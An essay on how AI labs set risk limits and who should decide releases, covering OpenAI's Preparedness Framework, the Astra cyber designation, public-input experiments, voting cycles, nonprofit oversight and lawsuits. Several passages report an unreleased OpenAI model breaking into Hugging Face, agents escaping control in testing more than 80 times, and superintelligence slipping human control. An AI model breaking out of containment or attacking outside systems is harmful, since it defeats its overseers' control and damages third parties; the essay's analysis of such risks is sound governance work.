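OpenAI defines these levels by what a model can do, without stating an acceptable likelihood of disaster. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes these capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which set an acceptable likelihood for a given harm, and recommends using both. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable and trace the steps by which a model could cause harm. It would then work out which capabilities would push the risk too high, and mostly act on tests for those capabilities, because it can measure them more reliably than the risk.

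OpenAI's published rules set no numerical ceiling on risk. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the Framework as a guide to "hard tradeoffs" and expects that some models' risks may become "unacceptable even relative to benefits". Under a strict ceiling, risks above the limit would be unacceptable whatever the benefits. In practice, the Framework requires OpenAI's leaders to stop and examine certain dangers, then leaves them to judge how much danger is acceptable.

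They had to make that judgment about Astra, a model with advanced programming and hacking abilities. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. By 18 August it had preliminary evidence, reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI was also dealing with a break-in by another of its unreleased models at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It said the two developments made it more urgent to improve how it monitored and contained its models throughout training.

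On 1 September OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and two days later it began a restricted release. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The designation therefore led to extra safeguards and narrower access but did not stop the release. The outcome is somewhere between options B and C, because most of the model is widely available but only vetted users can access its most dangerous abilities.

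OpenAI's caution in early August counts in favour of the Framework, because the company responded when it could no longer rule out the danger, without waiting for proof. The Hugging Face break-in also supports the requirement for safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had treated misuse for hacking as relatively low-stakes if a company serves a model from its own computers, since the company can withdraw the model once people clearly misuse it. But the Hugging Face break-in involved no customer, and OpenAI had not yet released the model.

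### OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits that would apply to every leading lab. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, a limit that no benefit can override. They argue that a system far beyond human understanding might escape human control even if it did exactly what its developers intended.

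Altman and Brockman propose two principles. The first is that there should be a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which can rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable themselves. The second is that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. These rising limits are consistent with a fixed refusal to lose control, since better safeguards could make a more capable system no more dangerous than a weaker one is today. But they don't say how small the chance of losing control must be.

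They would use perplexity alongside other tests to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. A lower score is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum score. For the first threshold, they would ask whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay published eight days earlier by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

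According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture improvements such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's scores, which come from its internal code. The newspaper notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit would lie, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In his post announcing the essay, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

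OpenAI had already suggested some of these details in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), which raised the possibility of limiting how fast capabilities grow each year and of requiring outside inspection for systems above a threshold. The 2026 essay includes thresholds but does not provide for outside inspection.

Even with an inspector, a lab could satisfy the second principle only on paper. Developers often present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that hurried staff using AI can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody in charge understands. They suggest testing whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, predict what would follow from it and challenge it,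 though they have not yet tried such tests on anyone.

### Where the number comes from

A lab that sets its ceiling at 0.05% has to explain why it didn't choose 0.5% or 0.005%. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries mainly set thresholds by looking at risks people already accept, such as driving, by copying another industry, or by comparing costs and benefits. Most seem to have copied, but their thresholds still differ enormously. A British authority accepts a one-in-a-million chance per year that transporting dangerous substances will cause an accident that kills 1,000 people. For fixed installations and tunnels, a Swiss authority accepts a yearly chance of one in 100 billion for an accident that deadly.

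Koessler and colleagues suspect that AI's benefits are too unlike those of other industries for copying their risk thresholds to work, so somebody may have to do a cost-benefit analysis. They interpret the common advice to ignore benefits once risk exceeds a threshold as advice about applying the threshold. Regulators or companies should always consider benefits when they set it.

This concedes much of the objection that setting a limit still involves weighing benefits. If a larger benefit would have justified a higher ceiling, then "no benefit can override the limit" means only that nobody may appeal to a benefit once the limit is set. Nozick and Rawls wanted a stronger rule, and so should anyone who objects that the victims never consented. The weaker rule is still worth having, because people who choose a number in advance don't yet know which release it will block and have less reason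 to skew it.

A rigid ceiling can also be plainly wrong. Suppose option B brought 100 million WELLBYs instead of one million, with the same 0.1% chance of an accident. The lab would still have to reject it, although the expected loss from the accident would be only about 1/300 of the benefit. Rejecting it is hard to defend when the accident would make people miserable for only a year, as in the example. It is easier to defend when the accident would be human extinction, though how much easier depends on how much future people count.

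British nuclear regulators leave some room for judgment by using two risk levels. They treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. If the lab adopted this scheme with levels of 0.05% and 0.001%, option C would fall between them, and the lab could release the agent to vetted institutions only after taking every reasonable precaution.

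### Risks that add up

A ceiling on the risk of each action doesn't limit how many actions a lab takes. If it takes 100 independent actions, each with a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A lab could also get a dangerous release under the ceiling by dividing it into five smaller ones. American regulators once had separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators replaced these with one limit on the total risk, roughly equal to the sum of the old limits.

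Limits per month have the same problem. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested that no company should run more than a 1% existential risk in any month, which over a year would allow about 11%. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out what a similar ceiling would guarantee while AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top experts at almost everything. He writes the risk in each month as a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe occurs if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of

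*P = 1 − e^(−H)*

In Gan's scenario, three companies together are allowed a hazard of up to 0.0492 a month for up to 30 months. The total hazard could reach about 1.48, so the ceiling only keeps the chance of catastrophe below about 77%. The risk in his simulations is much lower, at 8% for a plan that begins with a year of only safety research, because the hazard is below the ceiling for most of the period. Gan points out that a budget for the total hazard would limit the probability directly.

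A budget would also change how the lab compares its options. Suppose it allows itself a 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years, enough for about 20 actions at 0.05%. C gains 160,000 WELLBYs for each 0.01 percentage points of risk, B gains 60,000 and A gains 45,000, before subtracting the expected loss from the accident. C is the best use of the budget if the lab has enough other projects that are equally good. If the lab has no other use for the budget, it could choose B, which would take up only a tenth of it. A lab that objects to B on principle would also need the ceiling on each action.

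Any limit on danger may also conflict with staying ahead of rivals. Without safety research, the final system in Gan's scenario would have a hazard 57 times the ceiling. Even a lab that devoted all its computing power to safety would need at least 17 months to reduce the hazard to the ceiling, and it has 30 months in total before a rival could overtake it. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both the ceiling and the lead. His figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments and could be far off, but the conflict does not depend on the exact numbers, so a lab that treats its ceiling as absolute may have to fall behind.

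### Errors near the ceiling

Suppose better safeguards reduce B's estimated chance of an accident to 0.049%. B then falls below the 0.05% ceiling and is worth about 453,000 WELLBYs, far more than C. If the estimate rises to 0.051%, the lab must switch to C and give up about 382,000 WELLBYs. Yet the higher estimate means only two more accidents per 100,000 such releases, an expected loss of only 6,000 WELLBYs.

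Small errors do less harm at a lab that adds everything up, because it switches from B to C only where the two are worth almost the same. Under a ceiling, a slight mistake can determine whether the lab chooses a very good option or a mediocre one, and directors who want to release B have a strong reason to arrive at an estimate just under it, such as 0.049%.

Koessler and colleagues recognise this temptation and suggest that regulators check companies' estimates, or require separate experts to judge each step towards a disaster. For a biological attack, one expert might estimate how much a model helps someone obtain a pathogen, and another might estimate how much it helps them release it. A single expert would then find it hard to adjust the final figure to suit the company.

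The lab can also leave a safety margin. If it fears that its estimates could be five times too low, it can require an estimate below 0.01%, which C meets and B does not. A margin makes the lab less likely to approve something too dangerous, but more likely to reject something safe. Koessler and colleagues would use larger margins for more serious and less reversible harms. Dutch nuclear regulators go further and say that an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Their limit is one in 100,000 a year for ten deaths and one in ten million a year for a hundred, so the expected number of deaths they tolerate falls as the accident gets larger.

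Neither remedy makes the underlying estimates reliable, and Koessler and colleagues think estimates for advanced AI are still very unreliable. They favour risk thresholds, but for this reason they think thresholds should for now inform a lab's decisions rather than act as a strict ceiling.

### Limits as promises

The best remaining defence of a limit is that it stops a lab from making excuses. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to decide after the event that a risk was acceptable, and that fixing a number in advance makes this harder. A lab that expects pressure may do better with a crude rule than with a careful calculation that its directors can adjust. Some people who drink too much give up alcohol completely for the same reason, though they know one glass would do them little harm.

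A limit that no benefit can override works only if the lab can't easily change it when it becomes hard to follow. OpenAI has made revision a principle of its Framework, to avoid keeping safety methods that no longer work. In August 2026, shortly after finding that Astra might have Critical capability, it announced that it was rewriting the Framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A revision can make rules stricter, and OpenAI had good reasons to do that after the Hugging Face break-in. But in February 2026 Anthropic, a rival lab, weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

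A lab could make its promise harder to break by letting someone else enforce it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that when a model exceeds a threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could then veto the release. They would also prefer regulators to set the thresholds, because a company that accepts a risk to the public bears only a small part of the harm.

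## The case for letting people outside the lab decide

Koessler and colleagues' reason for letting regulators set risk thresholds also applies to a lab's other choices. If directors shouldn't decide how much danger the public must accept, they probably shouldn't decide how many hours saved make up for a lost job either.

People disagree about what counts as a benefit, and better estimates won't end the disagreement. For example, GiveWell's staff and the people it surveyed in Ghana and Kenya weighed lives against income differently. A lab's researchers have high salaries, technical training and a strong interest in AI, so they may weigh benefits differently from the people their work affects.

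The people harmed also have a claim to be heard, even if the lab would have reached the right answer without them. A clerk who loses her job to the agent in the example can reasonably complain that strangers traded her job for small gains to 20 million other people without asking her.

The last argument is that the lab is judging its own case. A judge must not hear a dispute about her own property, however honest she is. Directors of a nonprofit have no shareholders to please, but their researchers want to publish, their donors want results, and nobody likes to conclude that years of their own work did harm. At OpenAI, many staff also own shares.

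Supporters of this view have proposed different remedies. One is public deliberation, in which ordinary people learn about a question, discuss it and recommend an answer. Another is an independent board, which keeps the decision inside the organisation but gives it to people who gain nothing from the result. A third is state enforcement, in which an official or a court holds the lab to its promises. A lab might need more than one of these, because an independent board can still have an odd idea of what benefits humanity, and an official can enforce a promise without knowing what the public wants.

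### Experiments in asking the public

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI systems should follow. The programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, drew nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries. OpenAI said at the outset that the results would not bind it.

Konya and colleagues (2023) described one of these projects in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*. They asked members of the American public how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and questions about wars. Participants wrote down their views and rated other people's, and software picked out the statements that appealed to people who otherwise disagreed. A language model turned these into draft rules, which experts and the public revised before a final vote. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the rules,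 and support was at least 70% in every group by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman asked 500 Americans which values should guide a chatbot's answers to difficult personal questions, such as one from a girl considering an abortion. About 89% thought the result was fair, even if the group had not judged their own value the wisest. This is good evidence that people accepted the process, but not that it produced better answers.

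OpenAI summarised the lessons in January 2024. The teams found that people's opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. They struggled to recruit people with little internet access, and compromise was difficult when a small group felt strongly about an issue.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, trained a model on principles that members of the public chose. Anthropic already trained its Claude models to follow a written list of principles, which it called a constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, about 1,000 American adults used an online tool called Polis to propose principles and vote on one another's, contributing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers kept the statements that had broad support in both main opinion groups. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but it put more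 emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

The researchers then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social difference, such as age and religion. Public input therefore didn't measurably reduce quality, at least for small models.

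Both companies made some use of this work. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle about respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI set up a team to collect public input, and in August 2025 it reported a survey comparing the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they did not. Each company decided which suggestions to adopt.

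In these experiments, members of the public gave their views on how a chatbot should answer, but not on whether to release a model. Keeping only widely supported statements would also help less with that decision. Nearly everyone might agree that the clerical agent should be honest, secure and easy to use, yet disagree about whether to publish its weights.

### The Nonprofit Commission

OpenAI asked for advice on a larger scale in April 2025, when it set up a commission that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) spent three months consulting more than 500 people and 100 organisations, including unions, businesses, churches and schools. It chose whom to meet and had free access to OpenAI's senior researchers.

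The members found enthusiasm for OpenAI's mission but also doubts about a world where "all" too often "ends up meaning 'some'". They recommended spending on closing economic gaps, teaching people to understand and influence AI, and giving communities more say over grants. They also urged OpenAI to strengthen the nonprofit's independence and its commitment to safety.

The Commission's advice was not binding, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes. OpenAI still became much more generous afterwards. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the nonprofit gave $7.6 million in 2024 and promised in March 2026 to give at least $1 billion that year. The increase also followed a restructuring that made the nonprofit far richer, so it is hard to say how much the Commission contributed.

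OpenAI had asked the Commission how its philanthropy could address long-term problems. Even if the board had accepted every recommendation about grants, the public would have had no say in which models the company trained or released. The Commission also learned about people's concerns from organisations that claim to represent more than 7 million Americans, which tend to hear most from their active members. A random sample would have been a better guide to what the public thinks.

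### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose the lab in the example lets the public choose between publishing the agent's weights (A), offering access through its own servers (B) and giving access only to vetted institutions (C). Three people rank the options.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | A | B | C |
| Nurse | B | C | A |
| Union organiser | C | A | B |

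The shopkeeper wants an agent he can adapt as freely as possible. The nurse would like to use it too, but she wants the lab to be able to switch it off, so she ranks A last. The union organiser prefers to keep the agent away from most employers. If everyone is going to have it anyway, she would rather no single lab controlled it, so she ranks B last.

The shopkeeper and the organiser prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. The shopkeeper and the nurse prefer B to C, so B beats C. But the nurse and the organiser prefer C to A, so C beats A. Whichever option the lab chooses, a majority would prefer another. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

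Whoever sets the order of voting can then decide the result. If the group votes on A and B first and puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B and C, A wins, and if it starts with A and C, B wins. A lab that organised the vote could get any of the three by holding back the option it wanted until the second round.

Cycles needn't be common. If every ranking of three options is equally likely, three voters produce a cycle about 5.6% of the time, and a very large electorate about 8.8%. Real voters often think along similar lines, which makes cycles rarer. But changing the voting rule doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet four modest conditions at once. The conditions are that the method works for any set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, lets no single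 voter dictate the result, and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two.

Adding up WELLBYs avoids cycles because it uses the size of each person's gain or loss as well as the order of their preferences. But someone has to measure those gains and losses on a common scale, and many supporters of public decision-making don't trust the lab to make that judgment.

Deliberation can help if it leads people to see the options in the same way. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majorities don't cycle if everyone places the options along the same line, such as from most open to most closed, and likes each option less the further it is from their favourite. In the example, only the organiser's ranking breaks this pattern, because she puts the middle option last. If discussion persuaded her that keeping the off switch mattered more than limiting the lab's power, she would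 rank B above A. B would then beat both A and C, even though nobody had changed their first choice.

There is some evidence that this happens. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) studied events at which random samples of citizens discussed an issue with one another and with experts. Participants' rankings moved closer to Black's pattern, especially on issues that had received little public attention.

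But the organiser may have understood the choice. The risk of an accident and the concentration of power are separate concerns, and a good discussion might persuade the nurse to worry about both. Deliberation can clear up confusion about the options, but both concerns would remain, and drawing attention to the second might even create a cycle. A group in that position still needs a rule for choosing, and it should agree on the rule before anyone knows which option the rule favours.

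### Non-users, other countries and future people

The Commission, Konya's team and Anthropic all consulted people in the United States. A group of 1,000 people representing the world in proportion to population would include about 40 Americans and roughly 175 people each from India and China. A lab consulting such a group would have to work in dozens of languages, and some participants could not safely criticise their governments' use of AI. In 2023, Meta showed that part of this is feasible by working with Stanford University to hold discussions about AI chatbots with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

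People who don't use AI are easier to include. The lab can draw names by lottery from the whole population, as courts do for juries, instead of asking its customers. It then has to pay participants and help them get online, or the people with the least time and money will drop out.

Future people can't take part in a lab's decisions. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews whether public bodies consider the long term and makes recommendations to them but can't overrule them. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan as if they lived in 2060. Those residents gave more priority to difficult long-term problems than residents who planned from the present. A lab could appoint a similar advocate or run a similar exercise, but the advocate or participants would have to guess what future people want. They would also have to decide how much weight future people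 deserve, which a vote among living people can't settle fairly.

Under American law, a charity's beneficiaries usually can't sue it, so a state's attorney general acts for them. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes Attorney General Kathy Jennings as the representative of OpenAI's beneficiaries, whom it identifies as "all of humanity". Jennings is elected in Delaware, which has about a million residents, so people in Nairobi can't vote for or against her even though she represents them too.

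### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's first serious test of an independent board came in November 2023. The nonprofit's board controlled the company at the time, and a majority of its members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them but giving few details. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Many of the employees stood to profit from a planned sale of shares. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

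The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the decision last without support from the staff or the investors. They might have kept more of that support if they had explained their decision. An independent board in this position has to persuade other people that it is right, or be willing to see the company collapse.

Altman's dismissal and return also started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 OpenAI's leaders proposed a separate nonprofit that would focus on philanthropy and no longer oversee the business. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control because two elected officials, Jennings and California attorney general Rob Bonta, intervened.

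### What directors may weigh

When OpenAI split into a foundation and a company in October 2025, the attorneys general agreed not to object on certain conditions. The fullest list is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed. Under it, the foundation's directors owe duties to the foundation, its mission and its public beneficiaries. They alone appoint the company's directors, whom they can also remove.

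On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any ...". The foundation is a large stockholder, so on a plain reading the directors must ignore its financial interests too.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can order safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but can't serve on the board.

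OpenAI must also notify Bonta's office at least 21 days before agreeing to certain major changes, such as altering the company's mission. It must pay for any experts he needs to review those changes. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter. If the two sides disagree about the memorandum, they go to court in San Francisco.

These conditions don't specify how directors should compare benefits and harms. A director who thinks wide access to a model would do much good can weigh that against the danger, because both concern the mission. She might even argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals. The rule forbids her to count stockholders' gains for their own sake, but it doesn't clearly stop her from treating the company's income as a means to benefit humanity.

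The effect of the conditions also depends on what counts as "safety and security." If they applied to the lab in the example, its directors would have to ignore profit when judging the chance of an accident. They could probably consider profit when judging the 200,000 lost jobs, which look more like an economic harm than a safety matter. Surveillance could count as either. In its September update, Not For Private Gain criticized OpenAI for not publishing its interpretation of the phrase.

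### Overlapping boards and a $167 billion foundation

The day after the restructuring, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter testified at a trial in 2026 that his committee had formally asked to delay two models, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that he had met no resistance. His account weakens Weissman's claim, but without dates or reasons, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how serious the disagreements were.

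A board can use its power to halt a release only if it learns of the danger. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee, whose members serve part-time, had its own staff. In the weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI employees linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that there was no need to stop it. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee.

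Critics also object that the same people run both organisations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation as saying that the arrangement "does not speak to independent decision-making". OpenAI's *Our structure* says the overlap is meant to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit, since two boards that rarely spoke could leave the foundation ignorant of the company's plans, and the dismissal in 2023 showed how badly a split between a board and its company can end.

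OpenAI had promised to appoint a second director who would serve only the foundation. In September 2026 it chose Paul Christiano, who led its research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the American government. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that Christiano would strengthen oversight and the safety committee's work.

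The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by campaigners, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", since nine of the foundation's 11 directors still served on both boards. It also cited trial documents about OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which it says Altman, Brockman and another director own shares. The campaign opposes the arrangement and so is not neutral, but the number of shared directors is easy to check.

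Adding more foundation-only directors would not remove every financial interest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports the value of the foundation's holdings at the end of 2025, of which $140.2 billion was in shares and the rest in rights to further shares. If halting a release lowered the share price by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on its shares alone, more than the $1 billion in grants it promised for 2026. A director with no shares of her own might still hesitate to halt a release, because the lost money could have paid for medical research.

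A lab can avoid this, as LawZero does, by not owning a business. But it then depends on donors, who can also withdraw their money if they dislike a decision. A board would find it easier to say no if the lab had many donors, or savings in unrelated investments.

### Who can take a nonprofit lab to court

Musk, who gave money to OpenAI in its early years, sued the company and its leaders, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission in pursuit of profit. *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in 2026, and in May the court dismissed his claims because he had brought them too late, without deciding what the mission requires. Such time limits are a particular problem for a promise to benefit humanity, because a lab can drift from it gradually, and by the time the change is obvious it may be too late to sue over the early steps.

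California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta accuses both the foundation and the company of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. He argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to be singling out the company for a problem that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the attack.

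Bonta is suing under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance that also apply to ordinary businesses, so a court could rule against OpenAI without deciding what benefits humanity. But the nuisance claim would require some weighing of benefits and harms. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that the harm unsafe tests could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs the tests' value to society. If the case gets that far, a judge may have to make the kind of comparison that OpenAI has never published.

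The state is asking the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

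State officials have interests of their own. California's memorandum includes a promise to keep both headquarters in the state, subject to the directors' duties. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), investment in AI companies, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. To his credit, Bonta sued anyway, but a future attorney general might be more reluctant to act against a company that brings in so much money.

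### Delay, majorities and missing information

A lab can consult the public quickly. Konya and colleagues developed a set of rules with more than 1,500 participants in two weeks for about $10,000, which a small lab could afford. Slower consultations may not be ready in time for urgent decisions. The Commission took three months to advise on grants, while OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to a restricted release in less than four weeks. But a lab can also ask people in advance how much risk they would accept or how they would compare lost jobs with time saved, then use their answers in many decisions. It would need to ask again from time to time, since OpenAI's grant holders found that opinions change.

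Public votes can also be unfair, because a majority vote counts how many people gain and lose but not how much. Under option B, the agent has 20 million users and 200,000 people lose their jobs. If all of them voted in their own interest, about 99% would vote for release. The result would be the same if each user gained only 0.01 points of life satisfaction instead of 0.05, even though users would then gain 200,000 WELLBYs in total and displaced workers would lose 400,000.

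Supporters of public decisions can reply that people don't vote only for themselves, especially after they have met a clerk who expects to lose her job. A lab deciding alone might also be no kinder, they can add, since B still comes out ahead of C when the original estimates are added up, despite the job losses. If a lab required a majority in every affected group, much as the Polis researchers looked for agreement across opinion groups, the clerks could block an agent that brought 100 million WELLBYs to everyone else. A fixed limit on what any group may suffer, or a duty to compensate those who lose, would protect the clerks without giving them a veto.

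The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders don't know enough. Members of the public can't estimate the chance that a new model will escape its test environment, and an outside expert can't do it well without access to the lab's results. But the lab can't tell whether the chance of the accident in the example is 0.1% or 0.18% either. The public is better placed to judge how bad the harms would be and what risk is worth taking. It would be sensible for people with technical knowledge, including some who don't work for the lab, to make the estimates, and for a random sample of the public to set the weights.

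This division works only if the estimates are presented to the public honestly. A lab that chooses the experts, writes the briefing and selects the questions can influence the answer as surely as one that sets the order of votes. Critics should therefore be able to question the lab's experts in front of the participants. Some information, such as a working method for breaking into a hospital's computers, is too dangerous to share with hundreds of people, so a smaller group would have to examine it in confidence. An attorney general can subpoena documents, as Bonta's office did in October 2026, but a citizens' panel has to rely on what the lab agrees to show it.

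## The case for small steps that can be reversed

Neither experts nor a citizens' panel can tell the lab exactly how likely an accident with the clerical agent is. People who favour small steps think the lab should accept this uncertainty and choose actions it can learn from and undo, rather than try to identify the best option in advance.

The British technology scholar David Collingridge argued for such a policy in 1980. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that he believed people who launch a new technology know too little about its effects to maximise their expected gain. He advised them to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that they can discover a mistake quickly and fix it at little expense.

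Mistakes are usually easier to notice than to predict. A lab that publishes its agent's weights can't recall them, so it must judge the danger correctly beforehand. A lab that keeps the agent on its own servers can still limit the damage if it is wrong about the danger, the benefit or the public's wishes. People who disagree may also find a trial easier to accept. A shopkeeper and a union organiser, for example, might both accept a six-month trial of an arrangement that one of them would reject as permanent.

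### Effects that nobody can foresee

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people have almost no idea of the overall consequences of their actions. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), illustrates the problem with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them delay other people by a few seconds, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A few seconds is enough to change which child they conceive, and so everything that the child and its descendants do. A lab that releases an agent to 20 million people affects far more lives than someone who helps one person across the road.

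It is tempting to assume that the unforeseeable good and bad effects cancel out. Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to show that they probably don't. Suppose an action has *n* unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. For large *n*, the average size of the total, ignoring whether it is positive or negative, is about

*√(2n/π)*

With 100 effects the average is about 8 units, and with 10,000 it is about 80. Most of the effects cancel, but the remainder grows as the number of effects grows, and it can easily exceed the effects the lab foresaw. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one action will turn out better than another.

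She doesn't think this prevents people from comparing expected values. For every story in which releasing the agent leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which withholding it does. If the lab gives both stories the same probability, they don't change the difference in expected value between the two options.

Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which tells people to give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no reason to favour one over another. The principle can produce contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book might give red a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or one tenth, because red is one of ten colours on a list. Greaves replies that these contradictions are a reason to restrict the principle rather than abandon it, since doctors use something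 like it to draw conclusions from medical trials. Her reply is convincing for stories that mirror each other exactly.

Other long-term effects have no such mirror image. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The effect could be larger than the benefit to the children, and nobody knows how to weigh the arguments. She calls this complex cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a 2019 discussion note, disputes her distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes.

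A lab faces complex cluelessness too. Releasing a capable agent may help society learn to manage AI while the stakes are low, or it may make people dependent on systems they can't control. Greaves tentatively explores the idea that someone in this position should work with a range of probabilities. Suppose experts put option B's chance of an accident anywhere between 0.05% and 0.3%, and nobody can say which figure is best. A has the highest expected value at the bottom of the range, C at the top and B in between. Under a liberal rule, the lab may choose any option unless another is better across the whole range. This permits A, B and C but excludes D, because C is always better than D. Under a restrictive rule, the lab may choose an option only if no other is better anywhere in the range, which rules out all four. A lab that follows the liberal rule still has to choose among three very different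 options, and it could reasonably prefer one it can reverse.

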